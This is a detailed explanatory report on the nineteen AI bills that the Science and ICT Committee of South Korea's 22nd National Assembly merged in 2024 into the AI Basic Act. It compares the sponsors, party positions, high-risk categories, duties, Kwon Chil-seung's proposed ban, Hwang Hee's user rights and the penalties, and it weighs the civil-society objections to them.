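# The nineteen AI bills before South Korea's Science and ICT Committee in 2024

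## The committee, the nineteen bills and their sponsors

South Korea's AI Basic Act is a general law on artificial intelligence. It commits the government to supporting the AI industry and puts duties on companies that offer certain kinds of AI. The National Assembly, a single chamber of 300 members, passed it on 26 December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. Only the European Union had a comparable law when the Assembly voted.

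Between the end of May and November 2024, members of the newly elected 22nd Assembly introduced nineteen separate bills on AI. The Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee ("the committee") examined all of them and in November wrote one new bill to replace them. This merged bill became the Act. The count of nineteen appears in both OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI policies, and Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a Seoul law firm's bulletin that names every sponsor.

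### How a member's bill becomes law

The Assembly does most of its legislative work in standing committees, each of which oversees a group of ministries and agencies. The Science and ICT Committee oversees the Ministry of Science and ICT ("the ministry"), the broadcasting regulator and the nuclear safety regulator, so it has to divide its time between AI and very different business. In mid-November 2024, while the AI bills were still pending, its calendar also included a two-day confirmation hearing for the head of KBS, the public broadcaster.

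The Ministry of Government Legislation's *법률안의 국회심의* (2026), a chapter of the government's handbook on lawmaking, describes how a bill reaches a committee. A member of the National Assembly needs ten signatures, including their own, to introduce a bill. One signatory is normally the lead sponsor, whose name the bill carries. If the signatories come from different parliamentary groups, they may name up to three lead sponsors. The Speaker then refers the bill to the committee responsible for its subject.

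A bill for a new law must normally wait twenty days before the committee can take it up. The sponsor then explains its purpose, the committee's expert staff report on it, and the members hold a general debate. New laws also require a public hearing unless the committee votes to skip it. After the debate, the bill goes to a subcommittee, which does the detailed work and can redraft the text. The full committee then reads the bill clause by clause and votes on it. A majority of members must be present, and a majority of those present must agree.

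The bill then goes to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which checks whether the text conflicts with the constitution or other statutes and whether the wording is accurate. Since 2021 the National Assembly Act has expressly barred the committee from going beyond that. The plenary, the sitting of the whole Assembly, votes last. Once it approves a bill, the president has fifteen days to promulgate it or send it back. The plenary hardly ever objects to what a standing committee has approved, and according to the handbook, most bills all but become law at the committee stage.

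When several bills on one subject are pending, the committee can examine them, draft a single new text called a committee alternative, and vote not to send the originals to the plenary. The originals then lapse unless thirty Assembly members ask within seven days for a plenary vote on them. In the handbook's example, the committee replaces four bills to amend the Road Traffic Act with one text, and its chair becomes the formal proposer. In 2024 the chair was Choi Min-hee, whose own AI bill was among the nineteen.

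A committee alternative has to share the general purpose of the original bills, but the committee may rewrite their content completely. Any of the nineteen bills can therefore count as merged even if very little of it survives.

### The bills that lapsed in May 2024

Members of the previous Assembly, the 21st, had introduced nine AI bills from July 2020 onwards, according to *Latest Legislative Trends in Korea Regarding AI* (2024), a survey by Lee & Ko, another Korean law firm. In February 2023 a subcommittee of the Science and ICT Committee approved a text that combined seven AI bills and had the ministry's support, according to Legal 500's *TMT*, a legal directory's guide to technology law. The combined text then stalled.

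One source of trouble was the principle of "permit first, regulate later". Under it, companies may develop and release new AI products by default, and the authorities restrict a product only if harm appears afterwards. According to Shin & Kim's *인공지능 관련 주요 법안 발의현황 및 정책 동향* (2023), a bill of 7 December 2022 put the principle into statutory language. But the bill also imposed some duties in advance on AI in high-risk fields, including a duty to notify users.

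Civil-society groups still objected. Four of them, including a committee of the lawyers' association Minbyun and the watchdog People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, returned to the subject in an opinion of 31 October 2024 (민변 디지털정보위원회, 정보인권연구소, 진보네트워크센터, 참여연대, *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서*, 2024). Their general complaint was that AI already in use threatened people's safety and rights while no rules applied to it. They also said that the 21st Assembly deleted the clause because of civil-society objections. If so, the dispute probably caused delay, but it cannot be the whole reason the text never reached the plenary. The nine bills lapsed when the Assembly's term ended on 29 May 2024, as all pending bills do at the end of a term.

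Lee & Ko found little difference in basic structure between the previous Assembly's bills and the new ones. Choi Min-hee's bill of November 2024 has the same title as the bill of December 2022, and Hwang Hee's "AI Responsibility" bill has the same title as one from February 2023. The disputed clause also reappeared in two bills, Kim Sung-won's and Kim Woo-young's, one from each side of the chamber.

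### The parties and the sponsors

In Korea the "ruling party" is the president's party, whether or not it controls the Assembly, and in 2024 it did not. President Yoon Suk Yeol's conservative People Power Party and its allied list had won 108 of the 300 seats in the April election. The Democratic Party and its allied list had won 175, the Rebuilding Korea Party 12, and other parties the remaining five. The opposition could pass a bill alone, but it lacked the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Seeking an AI law that both camps could accept was therefore much safer.

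Shin & Kim classify five of the nineteen bills as ruling-party, twelve as opposition and two as cross-party. Eleven of the twelve opposition sponsors were Democrats, and the other was Lee Hae-min of the Rebuilding Korea Party. Lee's bill had sixteen signatories, more than the party had lawmakers, so at least four came from outside it.

The lead sponsors of the cross-party pair are harder to identify. Shin & Kim listed both bills jointly under Cho Seung-lae, a Democrat, and Lee In-seon of the People Power Party. Each may have led one bill, or they may have led both together, which the rule on multiple lead sponsors would allow. The table gives each of them a row only for convenience.

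The titles and numbers of the first eleven bills come from the four civil-society groups, and the three dates come from Shin & Kim (2024), a weekly digest of new legislation. The English titles are translations. An empty cell means the detail is missing from these lists.

| Sponsor | Party | Title | Number | Date introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn Cheol-soo | People Power | Bill on Fostering the AI Industry and Securing Trust | 2200053 | |
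| Jeong Jeom-sig | People Power | Bill on the Development of AI and the Creation of a Foundation for Trust | 2200543 | |
| Jo In-cheol | Democratic | Bill on Fostering the AI Industry and Securing Trust | 2200673 | |
| Kim Sung-won | People Power | Bill on Fostering the AI Industry and Securing Trust | 2200675 | |
| Min Hyung-bae | Democratic | Basic Bill on AI Technology | 2201158 | |
| Kwon Chil-seung | Democratic | Bill on the Development and Use of AI | 2201399 | |
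| Han Min-soo | Democratic | AI Basic Bill | 2203072 | |
| Hwang Hee | Democratic | AI Responsibility Bill | 2203235 | |
| Bae Jun-young | People Power | Bill on the Promotion of AI Development and Social Responsibility | 2203297 | |
| Lee Hoon-ki | Democratic | Bill on the Development of AI and Securing Its Safety | 2203960 | |
| Kim Woo-young | Democratic | Special Bill on Promoting the AI Industry and Securing Trust | 2204250 | |
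| Lee Hae-min | Rebuilding Korea | Bill on Promoting the AI Industry and the Use of AI | | 11 November 2024 |
| Chung Dong-young | Democratic | Bill on Promoting the AI Industry | | 11 November 2024 |
| Choi Min-hee | Democratic | Bill on Fostering the AI Industry and Creating a Foundation for Trust | | 14 November 2024 |
| Lee Jeong-heon | Democratic | | | |
| Hwang Jung-a | Democratic | | | |
| Jeong Hee-yong | People Power | | | |
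| Cho Seung-lae | Democratic (cross-party bill) | | | |
| Lee In-seon | People Power (cross-party bill) | | | |

### From six bills to nineteen

The Assembly numbers its bills in order of arrival, and the first two digits of each number indicate which Assembly it is. Ahn Cheol-soo's bill was therefore the 53rd of the 22nd Assembly, which had opened on 30 May. By early August there were six AI bills, three from the ruling party and three from the Democrats. Going by the bill numbers, these were the ones from Ahn's to Kwon Chil-seung's. Four more had arrived by the committee's public hearing in September. Kim Woo-young's bill brought the total to eleven, the figure Lee & Ko give for 28 October. At that point the ruling party had four bills and the Democrats seven.

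The count then rose by eight in about a month. Five of the new bills came from the opposition and one from the ruling party, and the other two were the cross-party bills. Shin & Kim date three of the eight to one week in November. Some of the other five may predate November, since the earlier counts could have left out a bill that covered only part of the subject.

A bill that Choi Min-hee introduced on 14 November could not have completed the ordinary twenty-day wait before December, yet the committee merged it in November. The rules allow this in two ways. The committee can vote to waive the wait for urgent business. Or, if a subcommittee is already working on a closely related bill, the chair can consult the parties' representatives on the committee and send the new bill straight to the subcommittee, with no separate presentation, staff report or general debate. Either would have worked,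 but the second fits the situation well. It also means that the last bills probably received much less individual scrutiny than the first ones. Their sponsors still got a share in the merger, which is some reason to introduce a bill so late.

### The terms in the bills

Most of the sponsors used **high-risk-area AI** as their main regulatory category, meaning AI for use in listed fields such as energy, health care, hiring and lending. Kwon Chil-seung and Hwang Hee instead wrote "high-risk AI", which the civil-society groups preferred because a system can operate in a sensitive field without itself being dangerous. The merged bill uses a third term, **high-impact AI**, which Lee Hae-min had also used on 11 November. This term covers systems that both belong to a listed field and may seriously affect or endanger life, physical safety or basic rights.

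**Prohibited AI** is AI that nobody may develop or use. Of the first eleven bills, only Kwon's included this category. **Generative AI**, which appears in most of the bills, is AI that produces text, sound, images, video or similar output.

Two public bodies come up repeatedly. The National AI Committee decides national AI policy at the highest level and has no connection with the parliamentary committee that examined the bills. Depending on the bill, it would sit under the president or the prime minister. The government launched it on 26 September 2024, with the president as chair, before the bills were merged and before any statute provided for it. The AI Safety Institute, which some translators call the AI Safety Research Institute, is a state body that researches the risks of AI. The ministry planned to open it in November 2024, also before any statute provided for it.

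An administrative fine (*gwataeryo*) is a sum that an authority orders someone to pay, but it is not a criminal punishment. Under the merged bill, the ministry can conduct a fact-finding investigation of a company when officials discover or suspect a breach, or when somebody reports one.

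## Jeong Jeom-sig's bill and the bills that resemble it

Most of the other bills repeat large parts of Jeong Jeom-sig's bill. When four civil-society groups (민변 디지털정보위원회, 정보인권연구소, 진보네트워크센터 and 참여연대) compared the first eleven bills in October 2024, they mostly quoted Jeong's text to represent the rest. Their earlier opinion, dated 1 July, also focused on Jeong's bill.

Ahn Cheol-soo's earlier bill has nearly the same list of high-risk areas as Jeong's and the same kind of duties, so the resemblance doesn't make Jeong's bill the source of the others. Both sponsors, and those who followed them, probably worked from the text that a subcommittee of the previous Assembly approved in 2023.

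### Definitions

Article 2 of Jeong's bill defines AI as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning, perception, judgment and understanding language. Lee & Ko found the same core definition across the eleven bills. This definition is very broad. As the four groups point out, older software also imitated parts of human intelligence, and translation programs existed well before neural networks improved them. The groups wanted wording compatible with the OECD's, which defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

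The definitions of the people involved determine who has duties and whom those duties protect. In Jeong's bill, an "AI business operator" is anyone engaged in economic activity related to the AI industry, and a "user" is anyone who receives an AI product or service. A hospital that buys diagnostic software seems to be a user, because it receives the software from a developer, but also an operator, because it treats patients with it. Someone whose welfare claim a public agency screens with AI may be neither, since the agency is the one using the product.

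Ahn, Kwon Chil-seung and Hwang Hee dealt with part of this problem by dividing operators into those who develop AI and those who use it to offer something else. Kim Woo-young distinguished more clearly between a "provider", who develops and supplies AI, and an "operator", who runs it for their own work or services. The groups endorsed that distinction, although Kim kept the old definition of a user.

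### The nine high-risk areas

Jeong's bill classes AI as high-risk-area AI when its purpose falls under one of nine items:

1. supplying energy or drinking water
2. providing and using health care
3. medical devices
4. managing and operating nuclear material and nuclear facilities safely
5. analysing biometric information, such as faces, fingerprints and irises, in criminal investigations and arrests
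6. judgments or evaluations with a major effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan screening
7. the main operation of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems
8. decisions by public bodies that affect citizens, such as checking eligibility for a public service or collecting charges for it
9. any other AI with a major effect on safety, health or basic rights that a presidential decree names

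Six of the items refer to existing statutes, such as the Energy Act and the Medical Devices Act, so a company could usually tell whether its product belonged to a listed area. But the list takes little account of what the product does in that area. Read literally, the health-care item could cover an appointment-booking system as well as a diagnostic one. According to Lee & Ko, many of the bills let a company ask the science minister to confirm whether its AI was in the category, and some made this confirmation compulsory.

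The ninth item would have let the government lengthen the list by presidential decree, without going back to the Assembly. The four groups thought that too much depended on this power. They named areas that the list leaves out, including emotion recognition, educational assessment, court rulings, elections, and military and intelligence work. The sixth item is worded loosely enough to cover some of these. An exam that decides who gets a professional licence, for example, surely has a major effect on a person's rights. But a company that wanted to stay outside the category would also have had a reasonable argument.

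Seven other bills have much the same list: those of Ahn, Jo In-cheol, Min Hyung-bae, Han Min-soo, Bae Jun-young, Lee Hoon-ki and Kim Woo-young. The differences are small, but some would have mattered. Ahn added credit ratings and digital medical devices, and covered biometric processing in general instead of only in police work. Jo narrowed the biometric item to data that administrative agencies hold.

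Kim Sung-won's list is the shortest in this group, with no item for transport or for decisions by public bodies. Self-driving cars and automated welfare decisions would therefore have fallen outside the category unless another item covered them or the government added them by decree.

### The six duties

Article 28 of Jeong's bill gives businesses that work with high-risk-area AI six duties. They must set up and run a risk-management plan, keep documents that show what they have done to make the AI reliable, have a plan for protecting users, and assign people to supervise the AI. They must also prepare a way to explain the AI's final results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the data used to develop it. Finally, they must carry out whatever else the National AI Committee decides on for reliability and safety. Separately, most of the bills required anyone offering a product or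 service based on high-risk-area AI to tell users so in advance.

The duty to explain applies only "within the technically feasible range". This is a serious weakness because it would exempt systems that are hard to understand, which are the ones people most need explained. The four groups asked who would be accountable for an important decision if nobody could explain how the AI reached it.

Article 28 also fails to distinguish developers from the businesses that use their products. A hospital may know nothing about the training data behind its diagnostic software, and the developer can't supervise the doctors who use it. The groups wanted separate duties for each. For example, developers would have to assess their training data and give adequate information to the system's operators, who would have to monitor it and report accidents.

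The same seven bills shared these duties with only minor changes, and none of the eight penalized violations, but the bills from Jo, Han and Kim Woo-young let the science minister recommend that a business comply. Most of the bills also left testing and certification to voluntary private schemes, with ministry support. Lee & Ko, who advise companies, called this approach flexible and expected later regulations and guidelines to supply the detail. The groups saw the same lack of detail as a reason to doubt that the law would work. Both readings are fair, but a company deciding in 2024 how much to spend on compliance would have learned very little from Article 28.

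### Generative AI and the compute threshold

Under Jeong's bill, a business offering a product or service based on generative AI must tell users this beforehand and label the output as AI-generated. The bills of Ahn, Min, Han, Bae and Lee Hoon-ki impose the same two duties. The other five of the first eleven bills impose neither.

Jeong's bill goes further than any of these others by adding duties for providers of generative AI whose cumulative training compute exceeds a threshold. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to build a model, and lawmakers can use it as a rough stand-in for how capable the model may be. These providers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life cycle, and have a risk-management system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents.

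The bill leaves the threshold figure to a decree, so nobody could know in 2024 how many companies the rule would cover. A high enough threshold would have exempted every Korean developer. The rule is also limited to generative AI, although a large general-purpose model can also make predictions or support decisions. The four groups welcomed the duty but wanted it to cover all general-purpose AI.

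Kim Woo-young's bill has the nearest equivalent. It requires businesses working with "high-risk general-purpose foundation models" to report information about their training data, the results of safety evaluations and their cybersecurity measures. But it has no rule on notices or labels for generative AI.

### What individual sponsors added

Ahn mostly added principles. The typical bill in this family has three: AI should be safe, reliable and good for people's lives; policy should respect creativity and provide a safe environment for using AI; and the state should help people adapt to change. Ahn kept the first two and added non-discrimination, transparency and people's control over their personal information. Among the first eleven bills, only Kwon's and Hwang's had comparable principles on discrimination and transparency. A principle is much weaker than a duty, though officials might rely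 on it when they write the detailed rules.

Jo's constituency is in Gwangju, a south-western city that had been building an AI industrial cluster since 2020 at a cost of 426.5 billion won, with another 600 billion won planned by 2029. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Laying the Foundation for the Advancement of South Korea's AI Industry*, Jo announced the bill on 19 June 2024 and presented it as a way to make Gwangju the country's leading AI city. The bill would have the government designate AI clusters and support both the clusters and trial projects.

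Article 14 of Jo's bill adds a trial exemption from regulation, which would let companies test AI products in practice without meeting every existing rule. The four groups saw no need for it, because a law on the convergence of information and communications technologies already offers such exemptions. They were more sympathetic to Article 28, on an emergency stop function for AI products, but thought only high-risk AI needed one.

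The Asia Business Daily names nineteen co-sponsors of Jo's bill. One of them, Min, followed with a separate bill by early August. Min's version has the notice and labelling duties that Jo's lacks, and it puts the National AI Committee under the prime minister instead of the president. Apart from such changes, Min, Han and Bae added little to the shared text.

The main addition in Kim Sung-won's bill was the principle of "permit first, regulate later", in Article 11. Kim Woo-young's bill included the same principle in Article 14. Companies could already release most AI products without permission, so the clause would probably have changed little at first. It would have mattered mainly later, when a company could cite it against a ministry that wanted to restrict a product before it had caused any harm.

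The four groups strongly opposed both clauses. Their best argument against waiting to regulate is in their discussion of banned AI, where they warn that companies will resist a ban once they have developed the product. Companies will also resist milder restrictions at that point. But rules written early can easily address the wrong risks, and the vague duties in these bills suggest that lawmakers did not yet know what they wanted to require.

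Apart from the clause, the two Kims' bills are very different. Kim Sung-won's has the shortest list of high-risk areas and no special duties for generative AI. Kim Woo-young's has the full list, the clearest definitions and the reporting duty for foundation models. The clause therefore does not prove that a sponsor wanted no regulation in advance.

### Institutions

All of the first eleven bills would have put the Ministry of Science and ICT in charge of the law. They differ more in the bodies they place above, below and beside the ministry. The table is based on the comparison by the four groups. Some bills call the National AI Committee the "AI Committee".

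| Sponsor | National AI Committee under | National AI centre | AI Safety Institute | Industry association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn Cheol-soo | President | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jeong Jeom-sig | President | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jo In-cheol | President | No | No | Yes |
| Kim Sung-won | Prime minister | Yes | No | Yes |
| Min Hyung-bae | Prime minister | Yes | No | No |
| Kwon Chil-seung | Prime minister | Yes | No | No |
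| Han Min-soo | Prime minister | Yes | No | No |
| Hwang Hee | No such committee | No | No | No |
| Bae Jun-young | Prime minister | No | No | No |
| Lee Hoon-ki | President | No | No | No |
| Kim Woo-young | President | Yes | No | No |

The national AI centre would have worked under the ministry, giving technical support for its plans and carrying out surveys, research and education. Bae and Lee Hoon-ki proposed no body of that name, but both their bills penalise misuse of the name "AI Policy Centre", so they presumably planned something similar. Hwang instead proposed a committee to mediate disputes over AI.

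The eight bills with the shared list also provide for private "autonomous AI committees", a form of self-regulation. The groups feared that these committees and the industry associations would turn into business lobbies, and questioned why a statute should support them. The groups supported the AI Safety Institute, which only Ahn and Jeong, both from the ruling party, had included in their bills.

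### The eight later bills

The eight bills missing from Lee & Ko's October count are more varied than the first group. Two came from the Democrats Lee Jeong-heon and Hwang Jung-a. Shin & Kim's overview groups three others, by Lee Hae-min, Chung Dong-young and Choi Min-hee, as bills to promote the AI industry, but the official summaries printed further on show that this description fits only one of them well.

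The summary of Jeong's bill is almost entirely about international competition. It cites rankings that put South Korea sixth and seventh in the world on AI, and figures showing that the United States took about 62% of the $141.9 billion invested in the field worldwide in 2023. Jeong argued that American technology companies were taking the whole market because more investment tends to lead to better AI. The summary mentions no duties for companies.

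Choi complained that AI policy was scattered across ministries and programmes. Choi's bill would give the government a legal basis for supporting the industry, but also provide for measures to make AI trustworthy. In outline, it is close to Jeong's bill.

Lee Hae-min's bill covers promotion in Articles 15 to 22, including exemptions from regulation, and ethics, testing and certification in Articles 23 to 25. Articles 26 to 29 protect both users and "affected persons" from the risks of high-impact AI. The term "affected persons" addresses the gap in Jeong's definitions, since a welfare applicant can be an affected person without using the AI. Lee introduced the bill eleven days after the civil-society groups had complained about this gap, though the timing may be a coincidence.

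Two more of the nineteen bills followed the next week. Shin & Kim (2024), in the following issue of the same digest, list a Bill on Fostering and Developing the AI Industry by Jeong Hee-yong of the People Power Party, with sixteen signatories. They also list a Bill on Creating a Foundation for AI Safety and Trust under the joint names of Cho Seung-lae and Lee In-seon, with eleven signatories. At least one of the two cross-party bills was therefore a joint bill. A third AI bill from that week, by Seong Il-jong, was not included in the merger.

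### Did the parties want different laws?

The bills give only limited support to the idea that the conservative ruling party favored promoting AI and the opposition favored safety.

Three of the four ruling-party bills among the first eleven require notices and labels for generative AI, compared with three of the seven Democratic bills. Jeong's compute threshold and the AI Safety Institute also came from the ruling party. Apart from Hwang, who proposed no such committee, both parties split evenly between a committee under the president and one under the prime minister. Each party proposed one "permit first, regulate later" clause, and Chung, a Democrat, wrote one of the most promotional bills. Jo, another Democrat, proposed bigger tax credits for AI research in a separate bill in November.

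A sponsor's general outlook is a poor guide to a bill's text, as Ahn's bill shows. In The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party* (2026), Ahn accepted that basic risks need regulation but said the law should lean towards innovation and industry, because South Korea trails the United States and China in talent and capital. Yet his bill has a broader list of high-risk areas than Jeong's and stronger principles than most of the Democratic bills.

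The bills still differ somewhat by party. Kim Sung-won's bill had the lightest rules of the related bills, and the title of Jeong Hee-yong's bill mentions only industry. All three bills that let the minister recommend compliance came from Democrats. The boldest proposals among the first eleven bills, Kwon's ban on certain AI and Hwang's rights for users, also came from Democrats, but most Democratic sponsors adopted neither.

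## The bills that asked for stronger duties, bans or rights

Four Democrats each proposed a measure that most other sponsors left out. Kwon Chil-seung wanted to ban some AI altogether, Hwang Hee wanted to give people rights against companies that use AI, Kim Woo-young wanted to require reports on high-risk general-purpose models, and Lee Hoon-ki wanted to add an impact assessment. Kim and Lee added their measures to the shared list of high-risk areas and duties, while Kwon and Hwang wrote largely different bills.

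### Kwon Chil-seung's ban

Kwon's bill had fifteen signatories and appears in the law firm Shin & Kim's weekly digest, *세종Law Focus* (2024), for the first week of July. Article 21 bans the development and use of prohibited AI, defined in Lee & Ko's translation as AI that seriously infringes or threatens "human dignity and values, and human peace and safety". The bill gives no examples and leaves the government to list the types in a presidential decree.

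The bill itself contains exceptions. After deliberation by the National AI Committee, prohibited AI could still be used to find crime victims and missing children, or to prevent a terrorist attack or another substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety. It could also be used to answer investigators' requests and catch criminals.

Kwon's bill listed exceptions to its ban without specifying what it banned. Most of the exceptions resemble ones in the EU's AI Act that apply only to its ban on police use of real-time face recognition and similar identification in public places. They make sense for that ban because the police might well use such cameras to look for a missing child. Kwon's bill would have applied them to every type of prohibited AI, and the exception for "requests from investigators" could cover a great deal of police work.

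The four civil-society groups, 민변 디지털정보위원회, 정보인권연구소, 진보네트워크센터 and 참여연대, welcomed the proposal for a ban but objected to its drafting. They wanted the statute to name each banned type and allow only necessary exceptions. Their examples from the EU's law included bans on social credit scoring and on face databases built from internet pictures, which carry fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

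Kwon's bill also attached a penalty to the ban, which makes the missing list a more serious problem. South Korea's constitution lets the government fill in a statute by decree only within a scope that the statute defines, and this limit matters most when someone faces punishment. A threat to "human dignity" is a vague scope, so the clause would probably have needed redrafting even if the whole committee had supported a ban.

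Kwon's stated reasons for wanting a law were mainly commercial. In *Kwon Chil-seung, Democratic Party Lawmaker Who Proposed the 'AI Basic Act'*, an August 2024 interview in Asia Economy, the former minister for small businesses and startups said the aim was to promote the industry and keep private investment stable. Kwon thought having no rules or broad guidelines was a much greater risk than a delay over small disagreements. The interview also compares AI to a kitchen knife: the law forbids people to stab each other, but that doesn't mean it can control knife-making technology.

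The bill doesn't fit these aims very well. Kwon left the types of high-risk AI to a decree too, so a startup reading the bill could not tell whether its product would be banned, high-risk or neither. The ban also covers development as well as use, which in Kwon's comparison amounts to banning some knives.

Leaving the lists out can reasonably be defended, because Kwon wanted the state to revise the rules quickly as circumstances changed, and a government can amend a decree much faster than the Assembly can amend a statute. Kwon also wanted certainty, but the bill provides less of that, because investors can't rely for long on a rule that is so easy to change.

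The four groups had a better commercial argument for a ban. They pointed out that letting companies develop AI that the state may later prohibit could hold the industry back. An early ban would keep companies from wasting money on such AI, provided they could tell what the ban covered.

A list in the statute would have helped, but it would not have removed all doubt. The merged bill lists its high-impact fields, but *AI 기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향* (2025), a report from the free-market think tank CFE, found that companies still worried the category was vague and could apply very widely. The same companies were pleased that a law had removed some of the uncertainty about policy, which supports Kwon's basic point.

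### Hwang Hee's rights for users

Hwang's AI Responsibility Bill is the only one of the first eleven that gives individuals rights they could use against a company. Its high-risk fields include state investigations and prosecutions, immigration and asylum, and biometric recognition in general, each of which Jeong Jeom-sig's list omits or covers more narrowly.

Much of Hwang's bill seems to come from the previous Assembly. Digital Policy Alert's *Korea* (2023) is an English translation of the February 2023 bill with the same title, and its Articles 19 and 21 closely match the passages the four groups quote from Hwang's bill. The older text is therefore a reasonable guide to how the system would have worked, although Hwang may have changed some details.

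Article 19 is about developers of high-risk AI. They must:

- assess whether the AI poses a serious risk to people's lives or physical safety
- keep electronic documents for each stage of development
- keep records that allow someone to trace the results
- give information to users
- have people manage and supervise the AI
- strengthen cybersecurity during development

They must also tell users how the algorithm works in principle, though the 2023 text exempts trade secrets. Businesses that use high-risk AI to offer a product or service must instead monitor it continuously, tell users that they are using it, and explain any serious risks. Jeong's Article 28 does not make this distinction.

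The risk assessment covers death and injury, but several of Hwang's high-risk fields, including hiring and credit, mostly involve other kinds of harm. A developer could therefore complete the assessment honestly without checking whether its software discriminates against women.

Article 21 gives users the right to ask for an explanation and to object to or refuse a high-risk product or service. The company must tell users that it is using high-risk AI and that they have these rights. Users can also request data to check whether the AI has put them at a disadvantage. Under the 2023 text, if the company refuses, the user can take the request to the Information and Communications Strategy Committee, a government body. The committee can order the company to hand over the data, and the company must comply within seven days.

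The right to data is probably the most valuable of these, because people can rarely show that an algorithm treated them unfairly if only the company can see what the algorithm did. But the 2023 bill has no penalty for ignoring the order, and the four groups found no penalty in Hwang's bill.

In the 2023 version, Hwang's proposed mediation committee sits under the science ministry, has up to twenty members and must normally draft a settlement within sixty days. If both sides accept the draft, it has the same force as a settlement in court. But either side can reject it, and anyone who doesn't reply within fifteen days counts as having rejected it, so a company with a weak case could avoid a settlement by not replying.

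The groups objected mainly to the word "user", which the 2023 text defines as someone who uses a product or service that an AI business provides. The police may use AI to profile a suspect who has no idea it is involved, and it would be hard to call that person a user. The groups wanted the rights to cover everyone affected by a decision, and to include a right to complain to a regulator. They cited Articles 85 and 86 of the EU's AI Act, on complaints and explanations, and American rules that let people appeal decisions federal agencies make with AI.

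Despite its title, the bill supported industry, at least in its 2023 version. That text includes subsidies, help for small companies and permission to copy lawfully accessed works for data analysis. It also lets anyone develop or use AI unless the AI harms people or is likely to. The word "likely" would let officials act before any harm occurred.

### What Kim Woo-young and Lee Hoon-ki added

Kim Woo-young's bill defines providers and operators separately, but this only partly settles who has which role. A welfare agency that screens claims with software it has bought is clearly an operator, but it also meets the bill's definition of a user because it receives the software from a provider. The person claiming welfare fits none of the three definitions.

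Kim's bill was also the only one of the first eleven to define a general-purpose model. It would require companies to report on high-risk models' data, safety tests and security. This duty is weaker than Jeong's rule, which would require companies above the compute threshold to reduce the risks they find, because a company could satisfy Kim's clause by reporting a bad result.

Even so, a reporting duty could have helped officials by showing them what companies were testing for, which they needed to know before setting any standard. The four groups also wanted companies to publish an outline of their training data and explain how they dealt with copyright and personal information. They argued that people whose work or data a company had used would otherwise have no way to respond. A report that only officials see doesn't solve that problem. Kim's bill also contains the "permit first, regulate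 later" clause, so it is hard to describe as simply stricter than the others.

Lee Hoon-ki's bill adds an AI impact assessment, in which a business examines how its AI could affect people, ideally before using it on them. But the bill only requires businesses to try to carry one out, and it would be very difficult to prove that a company had not tried. The bill also leaves the assessment's content and method to a decree. The groups welcomed the idea but wanted the assessment to be compulsory at least for businesses using high-risk AI, as the National Human Rights Commission had recommended.

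South Korea already had some experience with this kind of wording. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report from two of the four groups, describes government guidelines for AI in online public services that say agencies must "strive" to guarantee people's rights to refuse the service, object and demand an explanation. The report still found no adequate guidance on how public bodies should develop or buy AI.

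### What the eleven bills punished

Most of the first eleven bills contain two standard penalty provisions aimed at the people administering the law. One treats private individuals who carry out official tasks as public officials, so that bribery and similar laws apply to them. The other punishes people who leak secrets they learned through their duties. The table shows what else the bills offered, according to the four groups' comparison.

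| Sponsor | Other penalties | If a business breaches its high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Kwon Chil-seung | For breaking the ban on prohibited AI | No penalty |
| Bae Jun-young, Lee Hoon-ki | For misusing the name "AI Policy Centre" | No penalty |
| Jo In-cheol, Han Min-soo, Kim Woo-young | None | No penalty, but the minister may recommend compliance |
| Ahn Cheol-soo, Jeong Jeom-sig, Kim Sung-won, Min Hyung-bae, Hwang Hee | None | No penalty |

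Bae's and Lee's bills would let the state punish a company for calling itself the AI Policy Centre, but not for leaving a high-risk system without human supervision, a difference I doubt anyone intended.

### Would the duties have had any effect?

In their opinion of 31 October 2024, the four groups argued that the high-risk duties would have almost no practical effect, because they required little and companies would feel no pressure to comply without a penalty. The groups considered a minister's recommendation better than nothing, but said a company could ignore that too.

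The groups accepted that the duties were too vague to punish anyone for breaking. It would be unfair to fine a company for lacking a "user protection plan" if nobody could say what the plan should contain or which users it should protect. The groups therefore wanted lawmakers to make the duties specific and add penalties at the same time. When the ministry said penalties needed social consensus, the groups asked whether the other provisions needed it too. If the changes took more public discussion, the groups wanted the Assembly to wait rather than rush through a law that would not work.

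The bills would probably have a little more than "almost no effect." A court hearing a damages claim might treat a breach of a statutory duty as a sign of negligence, and the documents that the bills required could serve as evidence. Large companies also tend to follow rules that their lawyers can point to. But these effects would mainly help people who could afford to sue, and would do little about companies that were careless or short of money.

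The ministry favoured few rules because South Korea was still at an early stage of adopting AI. Lee & Ko preferred flexible rules because highly prescriptive ones might impede innovation. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report from the American technology think tank ITIF, argued that the enacted law's labelling rules, compute threshold and high-impact category created paperwork without making companies more accountable.

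ITIF and the four groups both doubted that procedural duties would make companies accountable for harm. The groups wanted to add penalties and rights, while ITIF thought the duties wasted resources. They disagreed partly about whether the state could write good specific rules yet, and partly about who should bear the consequences if it waited.

The groups countered the "early stage" argument by listing harms that had already happened. In November 2023 an industrial robot mistook a worker for a box and crushed the worker to death. The next month, according to the groups, KB Kookmin Bank dismissed 240 call-centre agents at once after introducing AI customer service. Self-driving cars were already on the roads, and police, prosecutors and welfare services were adopting AI.

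These cases show that AI was no longer experimental, but they are weaker evidence for the particular duties the groups wanted. No rule on documents or explanations would have saved the call-centre jobs. The robot case is better evidence, because records would help investigators find out what went wrong. But Jeong's list doesn't clearly cover industrial robots, and the groups complained that it left out dangerous machinery.

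The groups argued more convincingly that promoting the industry did not require a new law. The Framework Act on Intelligence Informatization already gave the state a legal basis for supporting new technology, and the ministry had budgeted about 900 billion won for AI and digital innovation in 2025. People harmed by AI had much less to rely on, so the groups thought protection should be the bill's main purpose.

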